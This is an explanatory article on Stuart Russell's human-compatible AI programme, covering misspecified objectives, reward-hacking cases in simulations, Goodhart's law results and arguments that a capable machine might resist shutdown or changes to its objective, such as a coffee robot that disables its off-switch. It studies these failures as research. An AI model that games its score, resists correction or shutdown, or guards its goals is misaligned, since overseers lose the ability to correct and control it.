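# Stuart Russell's goal of human-compatible AI, and the problem of keeping machines' aims in line with human interests

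## What problem did Russell pose, and where did it come from?

Human-compatible AI is a research programme in computer science that aims to build machines that serve human interests even when they are more capable than the people they serve. Its founder, Stuart Russell, is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who wrote the widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* with Peter Norvig. The programme grew out of the question "What if we succeed?", which asks what happens if AI research reaches its goal of producing machines that equal or surpass people at every kind of thinking.

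Russell summarizes the problem on a profile page of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. He says that people have power over the world and other species because of their intelligence, and that they will eventually build machines more intelligent than they are. He asks how people can then permanently keep power over entities "far more powerful than ourselves".

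Russell does not want AI research to fail. In a 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he estimated that machines with general human-level ability would be worth at least 15 quadrillion dollars, and compared that sum to a magnet that pulls harder as the goal gets closer. The German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) asked him when he had turned from optimist to sceptic. He rejected the word "sceptic", saying that someone who makes sure reactors do not explode is not a sceptic about nuclear energy.

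Greater intelligence does not necessarily bring power. Human dominance over chimpanzees also rests on numbers, inherited tools and institutions. A new machine begins with none of these, though it may be able to use ours. Even a machine far more capable than people would not contest their control if it pursued nothing, or pursued exactly what they want. So Russell's argument rests mostly on what machines pursue, which depends on how people build them.

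### The standard model

In AI research, an agent is anything that perceives and acts, including robots, programs, people, companies and even thermostats. It need not act on someone else's behalf. An agent's objective is whatever its makers build or train it to achieve. They often write the objective as a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes.

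Actions rarely have certain outcomes, so the agent weighs each outcome's utility by its probability. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *s*, P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of *s* if the agent does *a*, and U(*s*) is the utility of *s*. Take a machine that is choosing a route to the airport. The motorway offers a 90% chance of arriving early (utility 10) and a 10% chance of missing the flight (utility −50), so its expected utility is 9 − 5 = 4. The back road gets the passenger there just in time for certain (utility 8), and the machine takes it. Now suppose the designer forgot about missed flights and left their utility at 0. The motorway scores 9, and the machine takes the motorway. The arithmetic is faultless both times, and nothing in it could reveal that a number was wrong.

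Reinforcement learning applies the same idea to a whole course of action. The designer supplies a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number. The agent tries things out, receives the numbers, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) so as to make the total

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

as large as it can on average. Here *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1.

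Developers train language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, in two stages. They first pretrain a model on enormous amounts of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next word or word fragment well. Then people rate the model's answers, or a program checks them, and reinforcement learning makes answers that score well more likely. When the ratings come from people, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

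Russell calls the usual way of building AI the standard model, in which people fix an objective and the machine optimises it. In the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell traces this model to a much older idea of rationality. Aristotle held that "we deliberate not about ends, but about means". In 1662 the French philosopher Antoine Arnauld accounted for uncertainty by proposing that people should maximise the expected value of the outcome. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility, the worth of an outcome to the person who gets it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the idea its modern form in 1944. They showed that anyone whose choices among gambles obey a few rules of consistency (never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, for instance) behaves as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

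When AI began in the 1940s and 1950s, researchers needed a definition of intelligence. Some tried to imitate human thinking, but the field adopted an idea from economics, that a machine is more intelligent the better its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. Neighbouring fields also take the objective as given. Control theorists minimise a cost, statisticians minimise a loss, and economists maximise utility, welfare or profit.

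Russell thinks the mistake was applying this definition to machines as well as people. It suits people because they are entitled to pursue their own ends, but machines have no such entitlement, and we want them to pursue *our* ends. Russell accepts that a machine's objective is ours if we wrote it down completely and correctly, and in that case the standard model is fine. His diagnosis therefore depends on the factual claim that, outside chess and the laboratory, people can hardly ever state in full what they want. When they try, the result is what Russell calls the King Midas problem, after the king who got exactly the golden touch he had asked for.

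### Warnings before Russell

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, discussed the danger of losing control of thinking machines in two talks in 1951. In one, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he said that even if people could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", we should feel greatly humbled as a species. He thought the danger remote, but likely to come within a thousand years if it came at all. In the other talk, he said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He referred the audience to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel about a country that has banned its machines.

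Scholars still disagree about how seriously to take this passage. Some read it as a joke, partly at the expense of intellectuals who feared for their jobs. Either way, Turing offers little argument for his prediction and does not explain why a machine that outstrips us would take control. Russell often quotes the passage. According to a University of Chicago lecture announcement, he thinks Turing was right to be concerned but wrong to think that doom is inevitable.

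Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), explained more of how machines could go wrong. Programs that learned to play checkers could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, which he took as evidence against the belief that a machine can only do what its makers put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener imagined a bottle factory that a machine runs for maximum output. Its owner goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also warned that a machine trained on war games might win on points at the cost of national survival. He argued that people who use such machines should make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want, and not just a "colorful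 imitation of it".

Russell put that sentence on his slides for the 2017 talk *Provably Beneficial AI*, but left out the clause in which Wiener says people cannot interfere because the machine's action is too fast and irrevocable. The bottle machine does nothing to prevent its owner from stopping it; the owner finds out too late. Slower machines and better instruments would, in principle, solve much of that problem, but not the problem of a machine that works to keep itself running.

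Elsewhere in the article, Wiener came near that harder problem through an analogy with slavery. Masters want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Russell's programme amounts to a bet that they can go together in machines. The clever Greek slave who ended up running his Roman master's affairs had purposes of his own, but makers can build a machine that has none.

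The case for expecting resistance came later, from people outside mainstream AI research. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that a system with harmless goals can still be harmful. He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain "drives", which he defined as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". One of these is a drive to improve themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom added two theses in *The superintelligent will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so people shouldn't rely on an intelligent machine to recognize that its goal is foolish and drop it. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these are useful for almost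 any final goal.

These two papers supplied an explanation that Turing had left out. If they are right, a machine with a badly chosen objective and enough ability would come into conflict with people, even if it had no malice and no wish to rule.

### From a closing chapter to a research programme

Russell had asked the question long before he worked on it. The first edition of the textbook, in 1994, ended with a chapter called "What if we succeed?". At the time, he told Handelsblatt, dangerous systems seemed very far off, and he assumed that researchers would find ways to prevent the dangers once they became apparent. He changed his mind during a sabbatical in Paris from 2012 to 2014. The field still had no real plan for reaching general human-level ability, but he could see that one might emerge, and he began to treat the chapter's title as a problem to solve.

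Russell made his concern public in 2014 in a comment on Edge, an online magazine that was running a discussion of "the myth of AI". He wrote that the worry is simply machines' ability to make high-quality decisions, not the idea that they will become conscious and turn evil. The quality of a decision here means how well it serves a utility function that people specified and may have got wrong.

A longer essay for Edge in 2015 turned this into a criticism of his own field: "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". AI researchers had worked hard on the first, with better search, better learning and better models of the world. They treated the utility function as somebody else's business, so that when a machine did something stupid they could call the decision excellent and blame the function. Russell would not accept the excuse. We expect people to learn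 what is desirable as well as what is true, and he saw no reason to expect less of a machine. He proposed a change in the goal of AI, from pure intelligence to intelligence that is provably aligned with human values. (Russell has since come to regret the word "alignment", the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported.)

The essay also responds to the objection that these concerns are centuries premature. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the extraction of energy from atoms as "moonshine." The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction. One well-chosen example cannot show that powerful AI is near, and Russell uses it only to show that an expert's confident denial gives little assurance.

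In an open letter in January 2015, the Future of Life Institute asked the field to make AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable. Russell co-wrote the accompanying list of research priorities. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Its aim, according to the slides for *Provably Beneficial AI*, was to "reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems".

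Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* brought the argument to a general audience. In *Book Review: Human Compatible* (2020), the blogger Scott Alexander noted that Russell assumes only that technology will keep advancing until machines are smarter than people. Bostrom's better-known book *Superintelligence* had dwelt on extreme scenarios, but Russell's argument doesn't require a sudden leap in ability or swarms of tiny robots. Alexander thought the book mattered partly because its existence proved that a leading AI scientist took the danger seriously enough to write a book about it.

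*Human Compatible* replaces the standard model with three principles, which Russell repeats in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The first is that the machine's "only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." The second is that the machine "is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." The third is that the "ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour." By preferences Russell means a person's ranking of whole possible futures, including everything in them that the person cares about. The 2017 slides referred to "human values" instead and called behaviour the "best" source of information about them. The word "values" can suggest that engineers should install a moral code, whereas "preferences" includes everyday wants, such as what to eat for breakfast, as well as views about justice, and the machine has to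 learn both.

The fourth edition of the textbook, published in 2020, no longer assumes that the machine knows its objective, and allows for a machine that is unsure what the people it works for want. Earlier editions had taught the standard model to a generation of students. Russell finds it strange that the field took so long to question this assumption. In the 1980s, AI researchers stopped assuming that a machine could know for certain the state of the world or the effects of its actions, and they built uncertainty about both into their methods. Most still treated the objective as known. Yet a program that recommends medical treatment, one of the standard applications of the time, cannot know in advance how a particular patient weighs a longer life against a more comfortable one.

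Russell has continued to raise the question. He appeared at the Hindustan Times leadership summit in November 2026, and the newspaper reported that month that he had asked who stays in control as AI agents gain autonomy.

### Three ways for a machine's aims to go wrong

People who worry about AI often have different failures in mind, and Russell's argument does not cover them all equally well.

Sometimes the makers state the wrong aim. In Wiener's bottle factory example, the machine does exactly what its instructions require, and the fault is in the instructions. The case against the standard model is about this kind of failure.

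A machine can also acquire an aim in training that nobody stated, even if its engineers stated their own aim correctly. Training rewards behaviour, and several aims may produce the same behaviour during training. For example, engineers might reward a delivery robot for reaching the exit in a hundred buildings that all have a green lamp above the exit door. A robot that heads for exits and one that heads for green lamps would earn identical rewards. The difference would show when the robot entered a building with a green lamp over the stairwell.

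In the 2024 talk, Russell described another route to the same failure, specific to language models. Developers train these models to imitate what people write, and people write in pursuit of goals. Russell argued that the simplest way to imitate a goal-driven system is to have internal goals, so the models will tend to acquire human goals and pursue them as their own. His example is the chatbot that tried to persuade a user to marry it, which he called "a perfectly normal human goal, but a perfectly deviant machine goal". This argument rests on simplicity and an anecdote. A model could represent human goals to predict what people will write without adopting them, much as a novelist represents a murderer's goals. Experiments are needed to find out how often real models adopt the goals they represent.

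Finally, the makers may want something harmful, in which case the worst machine is one that does exactly what they intend. Russell usually treats this separately, as misuse. *Human Compatible* has a chapter on it, which covers surveillance, drones and faked videos, among other things. In *What will happen if we succeed with artificial intelligence?* (2024), a speech at a Kavli Prize banquet in Oslo, he discussed misuse before turning to the loss of control.

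Real cases are not always easy to classify. A company that sets a recommendation program to maximise clicks has misstated its aim if it wanted contented users, but it may have stated its aim correctly if it wanted advertising revenue and did not much care about the users.

Russell has been fairly open that his proposal addresses the problem of misstated aims. In the 2024 talk, he said that machines that know they do not know the objective would avoid "at least the first problem where objectives are misspecified". The proposal does not resolve the problem of aims that arise in training. Its three principles describe the objective a machine ought to have, but a developer who accepts them still needs a training method that produces a machine with that objective, rather than one that merely behaved as if it had it during training.

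Russell's principles offer some protection in theory against people who would build machines to do harm, because they refer to human preferences in general, so a machine that followed them would have to count the victims' preferences too. But nothing obliges a criminal or an aggressive government to build such a machine. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell concedes that enforcement is the more troublesome part, since the world has done badly at containing malicious software.

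## Why can a slightly wrong objective lead to very bad results?

The king in Russell's King Midas problem starved because his touch turned even his food to gold. Midas did want gold, but his wish harmed him because it left out the other things he wanted and was granted in full.

Russell argues that when an objective includes only some of the things people value, a machine that is good at raising its score will take resources away from the rest. The things left out need some of the same money, land, time or energy as the things included. Taking these resources doesn't lower the machine's score, so nothing in the objective makes it stop while there are any left to take.

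In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), his comment on Edge, Russell put this in mathematical terms. Suppose a system optimises a function of *n* variables, but the objective depends on only *k* of them. The system will often push the other variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those, they may find the result highly undesirable. The extremes arise because the score contains nothing that would make the machine stop halfway. If taking one unit from an omitted variable helps, taking the next one usually helps as well. (Russell's "often" is needed, since a variable that makes no difference to the score can end up anywhere.)

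Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of a machine that maximises the number of smiles, which it does best by making each smile as small as possible. Maximisation systematically favours misreadings of "smile" at the edge of what is possible, whereas an ambiguous instruction alone might produce a random misreading.

### A budget with one thing missing

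Suppose people have 90 units of money to divide among three goods, and spending *a*, *b* and *c* on them has a true value of √*a* + √*b* + √*c*, so each extra unit spent on a good adds less than the one before. The designers forget *c* and give a machine the objective √*a* + √*b*. Spending starts at (20, 20, 50), and the machine moves money out of *c* to raise its score.

| Spending on *a*, *b*, *c* | Stated score | True value, square roots | True value, logarithms |
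|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 50 | 8.94 | 16.02 | 9.90 |
| 30, 30, 30 | 10.95 | 16.43 | 10.20 |
| 38.5, 38.5, 13 | 12.41 | 16.02 | 9.87 |
| 44.5, 44.5, 1 | 13.34 | 14.34 | 7.59 |
| 45, 45, 0 | 13.42 | 13.42 | no lower limit |

By the end, the stated score has risen from 8.94 to 13.42, while true value has fallen from 16.02 to 13.42. But true value rises at first, because *c* started with more than its share, and it peaks when all three goods stand at 30. It doesn't fall below its starting level until *c* drops below 13, so anyone who judged the machine by its early results would have been pleased. Most of the damage comes at the very end, where moving the last unit out of *c* adds 0.07 to the stated score and destroys *c*'s remaining value of 1.

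A fall from 16.02 to 13.42 is a loss of 16%, which is bad but not catastrophic. The last column shows the result if true value is instead ln *a* + ln *b* + ln *c*. Each tenfold cut in *c* then lowers the value by another 2.3, without limit as *c* approaches zero, and no amount of *a* and *b* within the budget can make up for the loss, just as no amount of gold could make up for Midas's lack of food. The harm from omitting a good from the objective therefore depends heavily on whether the other goods can compensate for it.

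### When omission is ruinous

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, both at Russell's centre in Berkeley, worked out the general conditions under which this happens. In their model, the world has *L* attributes, and people always prefer more of each. Each attribute has a minimum value, and a constraint, such as a budget, limits which combinations are possible. The designer can include only *J* attributes in the objective, where *J* is smaller than *L*. A robot then changes the world gradually and, in the long run, maximizes the stated objective.

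If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute its objective doesn't mention ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could raise its score by trading a little of it for more of a mentioned attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this outcome need not be bad, since the gains may outweigh the losses.

Their main theorem gives two conditions under which optimisation eventually drives true value below a given level, whichever attributes the designer included in the objective and whatever algorithm the robot uses. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than any level one chooses. Diminishing returns are enough to ensure this, given some technical assumptions. Second, some attribute left out of the objective must be able to fall so far that true value drops below the given level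 before the attribute reaches its minimum.

The condition on floors accounts for the difference between the last two columns of the table. With square roots, cutting spending on *c* to zero loses only the 7.07 that *c* contributed, whereas with logarithms the loss grows without limit as spending approaches zero. The theorem therefore implies very bad results only for incomplete objectives that omit something whose loss the other goods cannot make up for.

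Two remedies follow from the same model. One is to limit the robot's impact. If the robot can hold every unmentioned attribute exactly where it was, any gain in the stated score is a gain in true value. In the budget example this is safe but useless, because with *c* frozen at 50, the robot has 40 units to divide between *a* and *b*, and these are already divided in the best way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the remedy is also difficult in practice, since the robot would have to avoid disturbing a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

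The other remedy is for a person to check the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new objective or switch it off. This isn't guaranteed to help if the robot may waste resources, because between checks it could ruin an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain elsewhere. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which takes from unmentioned attributes only what it uses to improve mentioned ones. The person should then name the attributes on which an extra unit of resources currently does the most good, and change the objective before that stops being true. In the budget example, *a* and *b* are the right goods to name at the start. Someone who stops the robot when *c* reaches 30 gets 16.43, the best possible result.

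In the model, combining the remedies always leads to the best state. The person names the attribute that would gain most from extra resources and the one that would lose least by giving some up, holds the rest fixed, and repeats the process. From (20, 20, 50), trading *c* against *a* gives (35, 20, 35), and further trades approach (30, 30, 30).

These results assume that people know at each inspection what matters most, even if they cannot write it all down at once. A designer who had forgotten that *c* was valuable would not know when to step in. The results also assume that the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

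### Early cases

Russell and Norvig's textbook gives the example of a vacuum-cleaning robot scored by the amount of dirt it picks up. The robot can maximize its score by picking up dirt, dumping it back on the floor and picking it up again. Russell and Norvig recommend scoring the result people want, a clean floor, rather than the behaviour they think will produce it.

The robot is a thought experiment, but researchers have seen learning programs do similar things in games and simulations. They call it reward hacking: getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) recount several cases in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. A program in a racing game collected points by looping through the checkpoints and never finished the race. In a simple simulated garden, a program meant to water tomatoes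 went to a spot from which they all looked watered. Another program controlled a fleet of self-driving cars on a simulated highway and was meant to keep the average speed high. Its cars blocked an on-ramp so that other vehicles could not join.

Of these cases, the on-ramp is closest to Russell's argument, because the program improved the speed it was scored on at the expense of drivers whose waiting time the score didn't count. In the garden case, the score covered all the relevant goods but measured one of them badly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes cases where the scoring rule is flawed from cases where the program exploits a bug in its surroundings, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. These cases are good evidence that designers misstate what they want and that optimisers exploit the mistake, but they are poor evidence that disaster follows, since the worst result was a program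 that behaved absurdly.

### When an imperfect objective does no harm

Some errors in an objective do not affect which option a machine chooses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every option. The score still ranks the options correctly, so a machine that picks the top-scoring option picks the best one.

Omissions are also harmless when the omitted good does not share resources with the rest. If *c* had its own fund of 50 that the machine could not touch, leaving *c* out of the objective would do no harm. A chess program's objective leaves out nearly everything people care about, but no one suffers, because moving pieces on a board uses almost none of the resources those things depend on. The resources themselves have to be separate, because in the budget example the value of each good is already independent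 of the others and *c* is still unprotected.

Weak optimisation helps too, as the table suggests. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) sums up an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which one fixed scoring model stood in for human judges while training optimised an imperfect copy of it. The fixed model's score first rose, roughly with the square root of a measure of how far training had moved the system from its starting point, and then fell. Stopping early would have kept most of the gain, but the designers of a real system cannot see the true score, so they cannot tell from it when to stop.

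Not every imperfect score follows that curve. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write a measure as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the true goal and *ξ* is the error, and ask what happens to *G* among options with a very high *M*. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.) If both parts follow bell curves and *G* varies more than the error does, *G* keeps rising with *M*. If the parts are also independent, with a variance of 4 for *G* and 1 for the error, about 80% of a very high score comes from *G*. But if huge errors are much more common than huge true values, an extreme score is almost always due to error. In one of their examples, where large errors also tend to accompany small true values, *G* falls towards its minimum as *M* grows.

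Rare, large errors in a measure can do more harm than small, common ones. For example, picking the fastest of a million runners by stopwatch works well if every watch is off by about a tenth of a second. But if one watch in a thousand sometimes stops by itself, the winner will be someone whose watch stopped early. Majka and El-Mhamdi list as future work the empirical question of which kind of error is more like those in the objectives people give to machines.

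An imperfect objective can also be safe if the machine has only a finite list of options. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems by Skalse and colleagues about "unhackable" objectives, for which no change in behaviour raises the stated score while lowering true value. If a machine can choose from a continuous range of behaviours, then, under mild conditions, the only unhackable objectives are those equivalent to the true one and trivial ones that rate everything the same. If it must choose from a finite list, an imperfect but unhackable objective always exists, again under mild conditions, though it may be hard to find.

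What about asking for less? A machine told to make exactly 15 widgets seems safer than one told to make as many as possible. The Alignment Forum post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* argues that it is still not safe. Suppose the machine loses (*v* − 15)² points when it makes *v* widgets. Its expected score is then

−Var(*v*) − (E[*v*] − 15)²,

where E[*v*] is the average output and Var(*v*) measures how much output fluctuates. Ordinary good work brings the second term to zero. After that the machine can improve its score only by reducing the fluctuations, for instance by building spare capacity, taking over its suppliers or removing people who might interrupt production.

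The point is correct, but the incentive is much weaker. Suppose the variance is 4 and a failed grab for control would leave the factory making nothing, for a penalty of 225 points. Even a grab that removed all fluctuation would be worth trying only if it failed less than about 1.8% of the time. A machine whose goal was 10⁶⁰ widgets, and which found a way to make them, would accept almost any risk of failure. So modest targets make extreme behaviour less attractive, but they do not rule it out for a machine that is very sure of success.

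### Capability and reach

Capability here means skill at finding ways to raise the score, and reach means how much of the world the machine can affect. The budget example shows that the argument needs some of each. A perfect optimiser that could move only 5 of the 90 units would go to (22.5, 22.5, 45) and raise true value to 16.20. People would be worse off than at the start only if it took more than about 37 units from *c*. A machine that controlled the whole budget but divided it at random would produce an average true value of 15.18, well above the 13.42 produced by a perfect optimiser with the same control.

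Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, turned this contrast into theorems. They study fixed objectives that judge only outcomes, and they call a result catastrophic when it falls below a threshold set between two baselines. The upper one is what a machine achieves if it knows nothing about the world or about people's wishes, which is useless but benign. The lower one is what a highly capable machine achieves by pursuing an arbitrary objective. To stay above the threshold, a highly capable machine's objective must contain at least

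(1/*p*) × *D*

bits of information about what people want. Here *p* is the chance that a capable machine could bring about a given outcome, taking the most attainable one, and *D* grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/*p* arises because it is not enough to describe one acceptable outcome. The machine may find that one out of reach, so it needs a long list of alternatives. In their example of software that runs an electricity grid, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of entries.

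The bound assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, but people's values are much more regular than that. Marklund and colleagues partly relax the assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but they then suppose that a whole group is no easier to reach than a single member of it. That seems doubtful, because a group such as "the lights stay on and nobody is hurt" covers an enormous number of detailed histories, and a competent operator can usually bring about one of them. The theorem is better read as a precise statement of when the danger exists than as proof that real machines are in that position. Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, that however little information an objective carries, some choice of objective combined with some limited degree of optimisation does better than the benign baseline, provided the machine has something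 to improve on.

A simple optimiser can do damage if it reaches enough people. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records a 2019 exchange in which Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, said that people would have to be unbelievably stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. Russell replied that Facebook had done just that when it maximised clicks. He said its platform was "not super-smart" but was "super-powerful", because it reached billions of people for hours every day. The example doesn't show that such damage would be beyond repair, since Facebook changed the objective.

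### Adding the missing terms

LeCun drew the opposite lesson from the same story, arguing that because nobody can foresee every side effect, designers should make objectives easy to change and add a term whenever a problem appears. People have long done the same with laws and contracts, and machines should be easier to correct because engineers can alter their objectives directly. He compared a machine without such safeguards to a car without brakes.

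Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues provide evidence that a faulty objective can be repaired. They started with faulty objectives for four simulated tasks, including the highway and the tomatoes. The one for setting pandemic restrictions left out the political downside of lockdowns, so the program kept strict rules in place even when few people were infected. Their method collects judgements of whether the program's behaviour or a reference program's is better, and uses them to learn a correction to add to the faulty score. The correction mainly lowers the score of behaviour that the objective had rated too highly. In all four tasks the repaired objective led to better behaviour than the reference program's, and the method matched or beat the alternatives they tried, including learning an objective from scratch.

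The judge in these experiments was a simulation whose answers came from the true objective, with some noise added. Its answers could therefore reflect a political consequence that a human judge might overlook. In the fourth task, giving insulin to a simulated patient, the repaired objective eventually produced worse results when training ran longer than it had during the repair, so a correction that works at one level of optimisation may fail at a higher one.

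*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated systems of rules in which the researchers' system added a rule to close each loophole the optimiser found. New loopholes kept appearing over 100 rounds, often because a rule banned the visible form of a trick but left the mechanism intact. Patching did reduce what the optimiser could gain by cheating, though. The highest scores came early in most of the simulations, so the later loopholes were usually less profitable.

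People can also think they have fixed a fault when they haven't. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports on programming tasks that accepted wrong answers. An automated judge marked seven of them as repaired, but when the researchers ran the new tests, only one was.

Russell's reply to LeCun was about the difficulty of measuring some harms. Economists call harm that falls outside a decision-maker's objective an externality, and Russell regards externalities as the same problem as omitted variables. Governments can measure pollution and tax it, which in effect adds the missing term. Harm done by a system that changes what people believe or want is much harder to measure, so the term may never be added even when everyone suspects it is missing.

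Patching therefore suits failures that people can see, that develop slowly and that leave something to repair. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher in the debate, worried that it would work less well as systems became more capable, because they could more easily exploit gaps in their objectives, each mistake would do more damage, and people would have less time to respond. LeCun accepted that people must be able to correct objectives. He thought the remaining disagreement was over the risk of building a powerful system whose bad objective people could no longer change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model leaves out this risk, because its robot always accepts a new objective or an order to stop.

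## Why might a capable machine resist being corrected?

People can correct a faulty objective only if the machine lets them. It may not, because whatever its objective, it will usually do better if it stays on, keeps that objective and gains more resources. These are instrumental goals, meaning that they help to achieve something else, so a machine can come to pursue them even though nobody built them in.

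Russell sums up the argument by saying that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a 2019 Facebook exchange, he turned it into a mathematical problem. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. There is some chance that a person will switch the robot off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of a shutdown is *p*, the robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. So it presses the button even when *p* is one in a million. Russell stressed that the robot in this problem has no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

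In this problem, the robot loses nothing by pressing the button. If it instead lost an amount *c*, perhaps because other people would come running or because its objective also counts harm to the person, it would press the button only if *p* were greater than *c*. Much of the dispute over the coffee argument is about how large *c* would be for a real machine.

### What the argument assumes

The machine has to plan, choosing its actions by their later consequences. A thermostat has an objective in a loose sense, but it doesn't compare possible futures. Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) limits its hypothesis to "suitably strategic and intelligent agents" that plan in suitable ways. LeCun objected in 2019 that essentially no AI system met this condition, because engineers trained the systems in advance and the systems then did their task without consulting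 any objective, so they could not come up with a new strategy for achieving it. That objection applies less well to the language agents described in Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), in which a user states an objective in words, a language model draws up a plan, and the system carries it out, updating it as results come in.

To resist being switched off, a machine also has to know about the switch. Even an excellent chess program has no way to represent the plug in the wall, so it can't plan to stop someone from pulling it. Machines tend to lose this protection as they become more capable. Bostrom observes that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize what would help it, and a machine that has learned from human writing will have encountered descriptions of off switches.

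A machine with a longer-term goal has a reason to resist shutdown for longer. Bostrom's argument that a machine would try to preserve itself assumes a goal that extends some way into the future. LeCun pointed out that once a robot sent for coffee has brought it, the robot has no more reason to stay on and you can turn it off. He was right about that robot, but Russell's problem concerns a shutdown before the coffee arrives. A machine with an ongoing task, such as running an electricity grid, would never reach the point where its work is done and it has no reason to stay on. Short deadlines also discourage elaborate preparation. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow imagines a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its own mind would only delay the delivery.

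A machine with an incentive to resist correction can act on it only if it has the means. LeCun argued that physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and that its size and needs leave it open to physical attack. A virus, for example, can kill a person despite being far less intelligent. This vulnerability is a good reason to expect the first attempts at resistance to fail, but it protects people less as machines gain access to money, software and other machines.

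Finally, the machine must have little to lose under its own objective by resisting. This is true by design in the coffee problem, because the robot's only objective is to fetch coffee.

### Keeping the objective and gaining resources

Omohundro wrote of drives to protect oneself, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Bostrom thinks "drive" is misleading because it suggests a psychological urge. Most people have good reason to file their tax returns, because it avoids trouble that would interfere with other things, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it.

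A machine's resistance to having its objective changed matters even more for correction than its resistance to being switched off. Suppose engineers want to change a machine that makes as many bottles as possible into one that makes fewer, better bottles. Before the change, the machine can compare a future in which it accepts the new objective with one in which it doesn't. It scores both by its current objective, the number of bottles, so the future without the change scores higher. Bostrom considers keeping the current goal a more fundamental motive than survival for software, because software can copy itself. A copy with the same goal would serve that goal as well as the original does, but the original with a new goal would not.

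Bostrom allows exceptions to the idea that a machine will protect its goals from change. A machine might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it, or discard a part of its utility function that takes up more storage than it is worth. Gallow gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button changes its goal to pressing the right one, and pressing the right one changes it back, so the machine best serves its original goal by letting that goal change.

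*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects the idea that rationality favours keeping one's goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal does not fail to take a required means to any goal it has, because the old goal is no longer one of them. That may be right about what counts as irrational. But a machine built to maximise bottles decides before the change, while it still has that goal, so it will choose the future with more bottles. Gallow, who doubts most of Bostrom's list of instrumental goals, also finds a bias toward preserving desires.

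### Counting the options

Omohundro and Bostrom made their case in words. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved theorems. They described an environment as a finite set of states with actions that lead from one to another, left the rewards blank, and asked which actions would be best for most ways of filling them in. A cut-down version of their example looks like this:

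```
start --+-- switch off --> OFF  (forever)
        |
        +-- stay on --+--> A    (forever)
                      +--> B    (forever)
                      +--> C    (forever)
```

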